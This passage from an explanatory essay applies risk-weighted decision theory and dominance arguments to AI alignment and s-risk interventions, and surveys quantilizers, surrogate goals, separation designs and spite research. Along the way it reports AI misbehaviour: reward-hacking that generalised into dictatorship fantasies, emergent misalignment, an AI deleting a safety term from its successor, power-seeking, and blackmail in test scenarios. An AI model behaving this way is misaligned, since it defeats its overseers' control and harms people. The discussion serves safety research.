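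People can be more cautious than this, but Buchak thinks there is a limit to how cautious they can reasonably be. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half is close to that limit. This makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. If r is a power of p, the exponent is about 2.6 and the break-even k is about 18, so the intervention still passes at k = 10. However, r(0.5) only loosely constrains the weight given to a 1-in-1,000 disaster, and if r is steeper near 1, the intervention could fail at a much lower k.

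### Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Buchak's theory to raise a problem for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it a good one. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life.

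| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The best and worst futures each last a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time. In the miserable one, a small oligarchy might have enslaved nearly everyone. A donation to the fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the foundation raises it by the same amount. The other probabilities adjust in proportion. On average, the fund adds about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life and the foundation removes as many.

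Pettigrew then applies the risk function r(p) = pˣ and finds that the order reverses for exponents above 1.5, with the foundation best and the fund worst. The reversal doesn't require extreme caution. Someone with an exponent of 1.6 would prefer 35 happy lives for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, but would prefer that gamble to 30 for certain.

Such mild caution has a large effect because the best future, the long happy one, is so unlikely. Its chance starts at 1 in 100,000, so with an exponent of 1.6, a small increase in that chance counts only a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the chance of the worst future. The fund adds 100 times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, which isn't enough to compensate. If the best future instead had a 30 percent chance and the worst 0.3 percent, the gain from the best would outweigh the loss from the worst by about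 30 to 1, even with an exponent of 2. Good futures are about this likely in the running example, which is why the intervention is still acceptable under the cautious rule at k = 10.

Pettigrew's result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but other changes can reverse it. Someone with an exponent of 1.6 would prefer the fund if art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 8.5 times as valuable. The result can also change if donations to both charities improve the futures that people survive to see. As that improvement grows, someone with an exponent of 1.5 soon prefers the fund, but someone with an exponent of 2 still prefers the foundation even if the donations make the long happy future 18 times as likely relative to the miserable one.

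So far the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to all donors with an example in which the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure the whole group. Five would go on and three would rather descend. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

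The version published in 2024 keeps the numbers but replaces the climbers with a party during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the host can pay for better air filters or better food. Pettigrew doesn't advise hastening extinction in either version. He remains agnostic about the conclusion and thinks the argument may instead show that something is wrong with the ethical theory many longtermists rely on. He hopes readers will think harder about risk, but doesn't want them to change where they give.

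### Objections to being cautious on other people's behalf

Few people accept Pettigrew's conclusion, but those who reject it disagree about where the argument goes wrong. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) raise an objection that holds even if caution is justified. Someone desperate to avoid a long miserable future could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming or war instead of aiming for extinction. However cautious they are, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if the probability moves to decent futures rather than to extinction.

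Attempts to hasten extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would voluntarily stop having children, which leaves methods such as war, extreme climate change and reckless AI development. Any of these might leave some people alive but worse off. An advanced AI, for example, might disempower humanity without wiping it out.

These replies work well against the Quiet End Foundation, but they don't fully answer the person who refuses the running intervention at k = 40. That person is only declining to prevent extinction in a particular way, not trying to cause it. The useful part of the reply for them is the advice to look for a different intervention.

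Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question why anyone should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Many people share the intuition that the leader of the climbers should descend, but they think a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without consent would explain it more naturally. They don't claim that such a duty exists. The duty would also explain the intuition that a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is, whereas Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation. If people may reasonably complain that a decision was too bold, it is also unclear why a complaint that it was too timid should count for less.

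Future people raise a further difficulty, because the choice can affect who exists and how cautious they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone choosing whether to have a child now or wait and have a different one. The first child would grow up cautious and be either very happy or very unhappy, while the second would grow up loving risk and certainly be satisfied with life. The cautious child would have preferred the safe option and the risk-loving child would have preferred the gamble, so a parent who defers to the child they actually have will always have made the wrong choice.

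Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's own prospects. Suppose two equally cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok, hold a stake in a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Option E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
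| Option F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Both prefer F. Afryea likes the certainty of a million, while Beom-seok, who will probably get nothing either way, would rather have a 10 percent chance of five million than an 11 percent chance of one million. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two options produce the same pair of prizes, so a rule based only on total welfare ranks them equally. Respecting both people's preferences therefore requires working out each person's risk-weighted prospects before adding them up, whereas Pettigrew's calculation adds up everyone's welfare first.

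Mogensen's method gives no answer for people who would exist in only some outcomes, because nobody can calculate their prospects under an option that might never create them. This includes nearly everyone in the far future. In his reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew describes extinction as essentially the less risky option. If Mogensen is right, future people's caution is no reason to be cautious on their behalf, though a decision-maker may still be cautious for their own reasons.

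Caution of this kind also has strange consequences. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, civilisations on two planets have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. Someone who uses r(p) = p² thinks that neither gamble is worth taking. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it becomes able to prevent civilisation on the other planet, which has a 50 percent chance. If utopia is worth 100 and dystopia −100, the rule gives dying out now a score of −2 and waiting a score of −15.5, even though waiting might stop a second gamble that this person rejects. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia.

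### Almost stochastic dominance

In 2002, Leshno and Levy proposed almost stochastic dominance, which sets aside extreme preferences by allowing a small violation of the ordinary test. The size of the violation is the area between the two cumulative distributions where the intervention does worse, divided by the total area between them.

For the running example, this share is

ak / (ak + c + bd)

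which is 0.1/0.778, or about 0.13, at k = 10. It would be 0 if the intervention fully dominated doing nothing. At 0.5 the two options have the same average, so the share has to be below 0.5 for almost dominance.

If the share is ε, the intervention is at least as good for everyone whose utility function is at most 1/ε − 1 times as steep at its steepest point as at its flattest. At k = 10 this limit is 6.78, so someone who counts each unit of value below extinction five times as heavily as each unit above it will approve of the intervention, but someone who counts it eight times as heavily will not. In this example the limit equals the break-even k divided by the actual k, or 67.8/10, so almost dominance adds little to the break-even calculation when one number represents the whole worst class.

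The rule works best when the preferences it sets aside are bizarre, like those of an investor who refuses to risk a cent for a near-certain million. But people who weigh extreme suffering eight times as heavily as happiness hold a recognisable ethical view. If they have already included that weight in k, applying it again would count it twice. But if k describes only the classical utilitarian's scale, ignoring their view would settle the dispute by excluding one side.

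### How the rest of the universe can restore dominance

Tarsney has a more surprising way to make the dominance test decide between options. People who care about the total amount of value should also consider value that they can't affect, such as the lives of any beings in distant galaxies. Nobody knows how much of that value there is, or whether it is positive or negative. Tarsney shows that if this uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape, an option with a higher average value can dominate even though it wouldn't dominate without the uncertainty.

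In his simplest example, a risky act has a 50 percent chance of saving two lives and a 50 percent chance of causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because someone might die. For any level of total value x, the act lifts the total to at least x if it saves two lives and the background falls short of x by up to two units. It drops the total below x if it causes a death and the background exceeds x by less than one unit. The first range of background values is twice as wide as the second. So if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the act makes the total more likely to reach any given x, and it dominates doing nothing.

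Tarsney makes this more intuitive with Methuselah, the only being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a magic box will then add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. Playing safe no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, which was his reason for doing it. The gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100 happy years, or at least any other number.

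To apply this to the running example, suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale s is the average distance from the centre, measured in good futures. The hardest levels to satisfy are far below the centre, where the background becomes steadily less likely as it gets worse. The intervention passes the first-order test at those levels, and therefore at all others, if

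a(e^(k/s) − 1) ≤ b(1 − e^(−d/s)) + c(1 − e^(−1/s))

At k = 10 and s = 3, the left side of the condition is 0.270 and the right side is 0.195, so the test fails. At s = 4, they are 0.112 and 0.152, so the test passes. As s grows, the condition approaches ak ≤ c + bd, which is the test for average value.

| k | Violating share of the area | Scale s needed for dominance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
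| 10 | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | No scale is enough |

This affects the disagreement at k = 40, because nobody who follows Buchak's theory prefers a dominated option. If s is above 42, a cautious person who applies the theory to the total value of the world must approve of the intervention. They can refuse only by applying their caution to humanity's future alone. The same happens in Pettigrew's model. If the background has a scale above about 2 × 10¹⁸ happy life-years, roughly a fifth of the value of the long happy future, the Happy Future Fund dominates doing nothing, and nobody who respects dominance can prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

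Background uncertainty does less to help an option with a higher average become dominant when that option depends on tiny probabilities. Tarsney considers an act with a 50 percent chance of causing one death, and a background whose 95 percent range is 500 lives either way. If the act might also save two lives, the chance of saving them must be above 25 percent for the act to have a higher average than not acting, and above 25.2 percent for it to be dominant. If it might save 2,000 lives instead, the chance must be above 0.025 percent for a higher average and above 0.30 percent, twelve times as high, for dominance. Tarsney sees this as an advantage, because it lets people turn down long shots without ignoring small probabilities altogether. He also proposes dominance as the only rule of rational choice, so that people may choose any option that no other option dominates.

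### Testing the assumptions about the background

The first question is whether the background is uncertain enough. Tarsney suggests a spread equivalent to at least a billion happy lives, which he considers conservative. This is more than enough for ordinary charity but far too little here, because the unit is an entire good human future. At k = 10, the value of everything beyond human influence has to be uncertain by several times what humanity could ever achieve. That is possible, since the universe extends well beyond what people can observe and nobody knows how far, but it requires a lot of value or disvalue elsewhere.

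The shape of the distribution matters too. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the intervention in the running example never passes the test, however wide the distribution is. Far enough below the centre, the probability falls so steeply that the harmful range contains more of it than the helpful ones. Tarsney argues that such thin tails would be unreasonable, because they imply ever greater confidence about which of two nearly identical, enormous totals is likelier. Tails much heavier than those of a Laplace distribution change the result little. With a Cauchy distribution, the intervention passes at k = 10 if half the probability lies within 3 units of the centre but fails if half lies within 2. The equivalent threshold for a Laplace distribution is about 2.4 units.

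Tarsney adds that even slight credence in a heavy-tailed distribution gives a person's overall distribution heavy tails. This takes care of the extremes, but the test can still fail in the middle of the distribution. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rest of the universe contains nothing of value, good or bad, and that otherwise its value follows a Laplace distribution. The running intervention then fails the test at k = 10 whatever the scale. If the rest of the universe is empty, no background uncertainty masks the extra chance of ending up below extinction, and a large scale spreads the gains in the other case too thinly to make up for it. The intervention can pass at some scale only if the chance of an empty universe is below about 47 percent, so someone who suspects that humanity is alone can't use Tarsney's result.

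The result also requires the background to be independent of how things go on Earth. This is doubtful for AI, because other civilisations may have to solve the same problem. If alignment attempts tend to produce near misses here, perhaps they do elsewhere. Suppose that in the cases where the intervention would lead to the worst class, the rest of the universe is worth 10 units less, whatever people on Earth do. Because the harm then occurs where the rest of the universe is already worse, the scale needed at k = 10 rises from about 3.4 to 8.3.

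Tarsney admits he has little to say about the possibility that the universe is infinite, because nobody agrees on how to compare infinite worlds. He notes that maximising expected value has at least as much trouble with them.

### Worrying about making things worse oneself

People also sometimes reject a risky project because they don't want to be the one who made the world worse, even though they aren't especially worried about it turning out badly. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of caution can violate stochastic dominance.

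For example, suppose extinction, worth 0, and a good future, worth 1, are equally likely, and a policy would swap them. If humanity would have died out, it instead gets a future worth 1.1, and if it would have had the good future, it instead dies out. The policy dominates doing nothing, because the chance of extinction is still 50 percent and the good future is slightly better. But the policy makes a difference of either +1.1 or −1, so anyone who counts a loss they cause twice as heavily as a gain will reject it.

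In a more realistic case, alignment work prevents more outcomes worse than extinction than it causes. If the intervention in the running example removed 0.025 percentage points of terrible takeovers and added 0.01 points of equally bad near misses, it would dominate on the four-class scale. A researcher might still refuse to take part because they would be responsible for the near misses, whereas someone else would have been responsible for the takeovers. If the aim is to make the future as good as possible, refusing is a mistake because it leaves the worst outcomes more likely.

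Greaves and colleagues add that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. For example, 1,000 funders might each have a separate project with a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 percent chance of one unit of harm. If each counts their own harm double, none will fund their project, although the projects together would almost certainly do a great deal of good.

Greaves and colleagues claim that the refusal doesn't come from benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. They don't conclude that caring about one's own part in an outcome is always wrong. Many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and a researcher may have that kind of reason for refusing. However, someone can turn down the original running intervention out of concern for the world alone, because it raises the total chance of an outcome worse than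 extinction.

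## Changing the intervention so that the worst outcomes do not become likelier

People who disagree about k might still agree on a better intervention. In the running example, the share a of the averted extinction probability that goes to outcomes worse than extinction is 1 percent. If developers could cut a to zero or below without making the worst futures worse, the intervention would dominate doing nothing on the four-class scale, whatever k is.

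The safer version would probably reduce the chance of extinction by less. Suppose it adds no probability to the worst class and splits the probability it takes from extinction between flawed and good futures in the same ratio as before. The table shows how much of the original 10-point reduction it must achieve to match the original's average value.

| k | Points of extinction the safer version must avert |
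| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 4.1 |
| 67.8 or more | Any amount |

A classical utilitarian who puts k near 1 would give up only a tiny share of the averted extinction, while someone who puts k at 40 would give up more than half. In the example, bringing a to zero requires cutting v, the chance that a replacement future is worse than extinction, from about 1.25 percent to 0.25 percent.

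### Separation and the decoy term

One way to lower v is to stay far from designs that lead to outcomes worse than extinction, as Yudkowsky proposes in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. Two designs are close if a small error turns one into the other. An AI that maximises V, a complete description of human values, is close to one that maximises −V. Knowing V is also dangerous because the worst outcome according to V is the most effective threat anyone could make against the AI.

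Yudkowsky doesn't ask for the same distance from extinction, because he thinks anything powerful enough to save the world is a small error away from something that would destroy it. Designers can only try to prevent that error. Outcomes worse than extinction seem much harder to reach by accident, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone and only a few would lead it to keep people alive and suffering.

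One apparent fix is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's objective. W declares that the worst possible event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long, meaningless number on it. With illustrative values, the objective U = V + W looks like this:

| Outcome | V | W | U | −U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good future | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universe full of suffering | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
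| Universe full of the marked paper | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100 |

If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper instead of threatening to hurt people. But the decoy protects against a sign error only if the error reverses all of U. If it reverses V and leaves W alone, the AI still prefers a universe full of suffering.

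Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for another reason. An AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor would recognize that anybody who made the paper would do so only because the AI's objective mentions it. The AI could therefore better satisfy W by removing W from its successor's objective, since that makes the paper less likely to be made.

A second patch is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once unless the AI prevented it. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen. Designers would have to choose the event and its weight so that the AI spends only a little effort preventing it and doesn't neglect V.

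In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks the problem of deletion is solvable, since an AI could also care about keeping its objective unchanged. He admits it isn't clear how to build this in. A flat ban on changing the objective could block improvements nobody has thought of yet.

He also likes the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to pick two excellent outcomes, score one 1 and the other −1, and score everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about what the AI can bring about, both maximising and minimising this objective produce an excellent outcome. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering mentions another objective that is safe to reverse, one that counts happiness and ignores suffering. Its minimum is a universe without happiness, which could be empty. However, an AI with this objective would do nothing about suffering even if it worked correctly. Neither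 idea helps if the AI misunderstands what a happy mind is.

### Systems that do only limited tasks

Yudkowsky's solution is to build early AI systems that carry out particular tasks and avoid any other effects their operators haven't approved. Such a system doesn't need a complete description of human values, and especially not the part about fates worse than death. If its operators asked for a cancer drug and the sign of its objective flipped, it might prevent the drug from being made and cause as many unapproved effects as possible. That could kill everyone, but nothing in its objective would direct it towards causing suffering.

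The same reasoning counts against asking an early AI to learn all human values, because an AI that can work out V can also work out its minimum. As a compromise for systems that learn from labelled examples, Yudkowsky suggests that the people labelling the examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI never learns to tell them apart. He concedes that a simple error might still lead the AI to the full V.

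Readers raised two objections in the comments on Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One reader found it hard to picture how an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. Giving the worst outcomes the same label hides their order, but an AI that has learned that more pain is worse could probably infer the order by extending that pattern.

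An AI that doesn't distinguish extinction from something worse will choose whichever is less likely. If one plan carries a 1 percent chance of extinction and another a 0.9 percent chance of a future full of torture, the AI will choose the second. How much this matters depends on how often such choices come up and whether the operators notice them in time.

A limited-task system also does less good. It can't bring about a good future by itself, so people have to do that with its help, and someone with bad intentions could give it tasks. The design makes near misses less likely but doesn't reduce misuse.

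### What separation can mean for language models

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured how early in training language models pick up the idea of an evil character. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. At each of 17 snapshots, they had the model continue descriptions of situations involving a character who wants to harm people, and others involving a harmless one. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets as an "evil" direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it writes makes its answers more evil, for example by leading it to advise keeping the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet.

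The direction appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, the long initial phase in which the model learns from ordinary text. Directions from early snapshots still worked on the finished chatbot. Training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened their effect but didn't remove it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

Models trained this way therefore can't achieve separation in Yudkowsky's strict sense, where the AI lacks the information to identify terrible outcomes. Developers would have to filter the text from the start of training and remove most traces of cruelty, which are everywhere in human writing. But a model that can portray an evil character doesn't necessarily have evil goals, so developers can still try to keep detailed information about what people hate out of the objective they train the model to pursue.

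The shared label could help here. If every unacceptable answer got the same low score, a reversed reward like GPT-2's would favour unacceptable answers in general, not the most hated ones in particular. The drawback, which Arbital's second reader identified, is that the reward would not train the model to give a rude answer rather than instructions for a bioweapon.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

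A different approach is to assume that the objective will contain errors and limit how hard the AI pursues it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the "quantilizer", a design that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor published in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people might come up with, weighted by how likely people are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by its objective and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 percent instead of taking the best.

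For example, suppose people would consider 1,000 equally likely plans. The one that scores highest on the AI's objective would be a disaster because the objective leaves something out.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of the disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Copies people | 0.1% |
| Picks at random from the top 10% | 1% |
| Picks at random from the top 1% | 10% |
| Takes the highest-scoring plan | 100% |

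A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from copying people. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm.

The limit holds for any objective, even a reversed one. If the sign of its objective were flipped, a 10 percent quantilizer would pick from the tenth of human-like plans that people like least. The outcome would be bad, but far from the worst possible future. Cross and colleagues therefore see their theorems about catastrophic proxies as a reason to build systems like quantilizers.

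The limit is demanding in the running example. If a single choice by a 1 percent quantilizer settled the whole future, v would be guaranteed to stay at or below 0.25 percent only if human-like plans led to an outcome worse than extinction at most once in 40,000 times, and nobody knows whether the rate is that low.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and people would take each one 1 percent of the time. They would then cause the disaster once in a million attempts. An AI that separately picks from the top 10 percent of actions at each step could take each one 10 percent of the time, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts. That is 1,000 times as often as people would, compared with at most 10 times as often for a single choice. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

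*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, but asks where a trustworthy heap (the base distribution) would come from. It adds that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. MIRI answers a related worry by arguing that people rarely hand decisions to an AI that maximises a goal, so a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely do so either. A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its formal analysis of power-seeking, using a base distribution where every option is equally likely. If most high-scoring plans involve seizing resources, picking one of them at random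 wouldn't help.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simple games where the score given to the AI differed from what its designer wanted. In video pinball, for instance, an AI can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human games. By the designer's standard, they did better than score-maximising AIs in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a game about a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also showed that the guarantee holds when the objective overstates how good plans are, but not when it can understate this without limit.

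Research on language models provides related evidence. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate N of them and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Like quantilizing, this limits how much likelier any answer can become, in this case to at most N times. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the method can still select bad answers when the reward model is accurate only for typical ones. Training against a reward model can optimise harder, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results move further from the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and as the penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks. These findings support optimising less hard, although they concern bad text rather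 than outcomes worse than extinction.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AIs averse to risk instead. Suppose an AI's utility from x units of resources is 1 − e^(−x), which levels off at 1. A guaranteed payment of one unit is worth 0.63 to it, while a rebellion with a 60 percent chance of winning everything is worth at most 0.60, so it will take the payment even if its goals are bad. This works only while rebellion might fail, so it protects people from early systems better than from overwhelmingly powerful ones. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a co-author said that quantilizers are similar in spirit but that how to train one is an open problem.

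### Redirecting threats

Even an AI with the right values could face an outcome worse than extinction if another AI threatened to cause great suffering and carried out the threat. Surrogate goals are meant to make such threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought of his decoy independently.

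Baumann gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats and so decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm wide. If all goes well, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still give in and lose money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the only result is a useless sphere.

This works only if Bob believes that Alice really cares about the sphere, and once she does, she has a reason to hide it. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is less attractive, he may go back to death threats or punish her for changing her goals, and if it is more attractive, she'll face more extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive the two threats are. A threat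 to kill Alice also puts pressure on her family, who don't care about the sphere.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a user, for example by promising to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant. In a second version of each scenario, the person instead threatens to burn the same amount of their own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

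Simply explaining surrogate goals to the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method that uses one prompt to check whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, a second to translate it into the ordinary threat, and a third, which never mentions surrogate goals, to get a decision. In 1,216 other test situations, where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The tests used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and only let them give in or refuse. If an agent can also fight back or involve other parties, it's often unclear which response to a surrogate threat would match its response to an ordinary one.

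In later theory, surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* lists reasons why agents might still refuse such a change. If conflict becomes less harmful, an agent may demand more, much as drivers may go faster in safer cars. Agents might also insist on different, incompatible improvements.

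Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Some safety measures could prevent an AI from adopting one. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception to such a rule for cases where the AI can't reach any humans.

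### Preventing spite and cruelty

Researchers can also try to make sure that an AI that goes wrong doesn't want to hurt anyone. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. They describe four ways in which training could produce it:

- A reputation for spite makes other agents give in.
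- Hurting rivals wins games where only the relative score counts.
- The AI copies vengeful people.
- Some other lesson generalises badly.

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce spite in AI, including scoring agents on absolute performance, replacing games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and removing vengeful examples from the data. One risk is that competitors will offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful. The researchers expect this effect to be small and think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

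This work can help even when alignment fails. In the running example, takeovers that the intervention doesn't prevent contribute 0.075 percentage points to the final chance of the worst class, and the futures that replace averted takeovers contribute 0.125. Halving both would lower the total from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, its level without the intervention, so a would be zero.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* currently focuses on how traits such as sadism, spite and a wish to punish arise in language models. If AI is misaligned, the Center's researchers would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. *A Case for Model Persona Research* claims that preventing malicious personas, or characters, probably lowers both extinction risk and s-risks. If that is right, such work could pass the dominance test.

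Training on data that looks harmless can make a model behave maliciously. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research overview describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 16 percent of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. In another, a model that learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry to score well with a flawed grader, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship.

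One countermeasure from 2025 is inoculation prompting, where developers ask for the unwanted trait during training and leave the request out afterwards. For example, they might train a model on answers that are all in Spanish and all in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make Spanish the model's general habit, and without the instruction it later answers in English, still in capitals. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. But a prompt that resembles the training instruction can bring the trait back, and the method can weaken traits that developers want to keep.

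Two newer methods try to fix this. Stratified inoculation, from 2026, adds examples that developers are confident are safe, with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad trait. This reduced leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data. Inoculation adapters are small add-ons that supply the bad trait during training, and developers remove them afterwards. Across nine set-ups and five model families, they offered better trade-offs than earlier methods, though how much better is uncertain. The variants that preserved good traits best usually suppressed bad ones less and left more hidden triggers.

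These experiments measure what today's models write. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that the results would matter in a takeover only if an AI's early traits shaped its final goals. The "evil" direction in OLMo lasted from early pretraining to the finished chatbot. This shows that a representation can persist through training, but nobody has yet tracked a motive through training in the same way.

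### Comparing the approaches

The table compares four approaches with doing nothing. "Some evidence" means that tests on existing systems support the mechanism. For example, training reduced blackmail in fictional scenarios, and quantilizers exploited flawed scores less often. No test has measured how likely any of these outcomes is. The entries for slower development rest on mathematical models and reasoning, which count as argument here.

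| Approach | Worse than extinction | Extinction | Flawed survival | Good future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary alignment training | Up if v exceeds u, otherwise down (argument) | Down (some evidence) | Up (argument) | Up (argument) |
| Slower development | Down, unless the delay makes near misses or tyranny likelier (argument) | Down if developers use the time for safety research (argument) | Up (argument) | Up, but later (argument) |
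| Limited-task design | Fewer near misses, but misuse remains (argument) | Down if these systems replace more dangerous ones (argument) | Up (argument) | Up if people use the systems well (argument) |
| Reduced optimisation | Fewer extreme errors, but misuse remains (some evidence) | Down if the base distribution is safe (some evidence) | Up (argument) | Up, but by less if the best plans are also safe (argument) |
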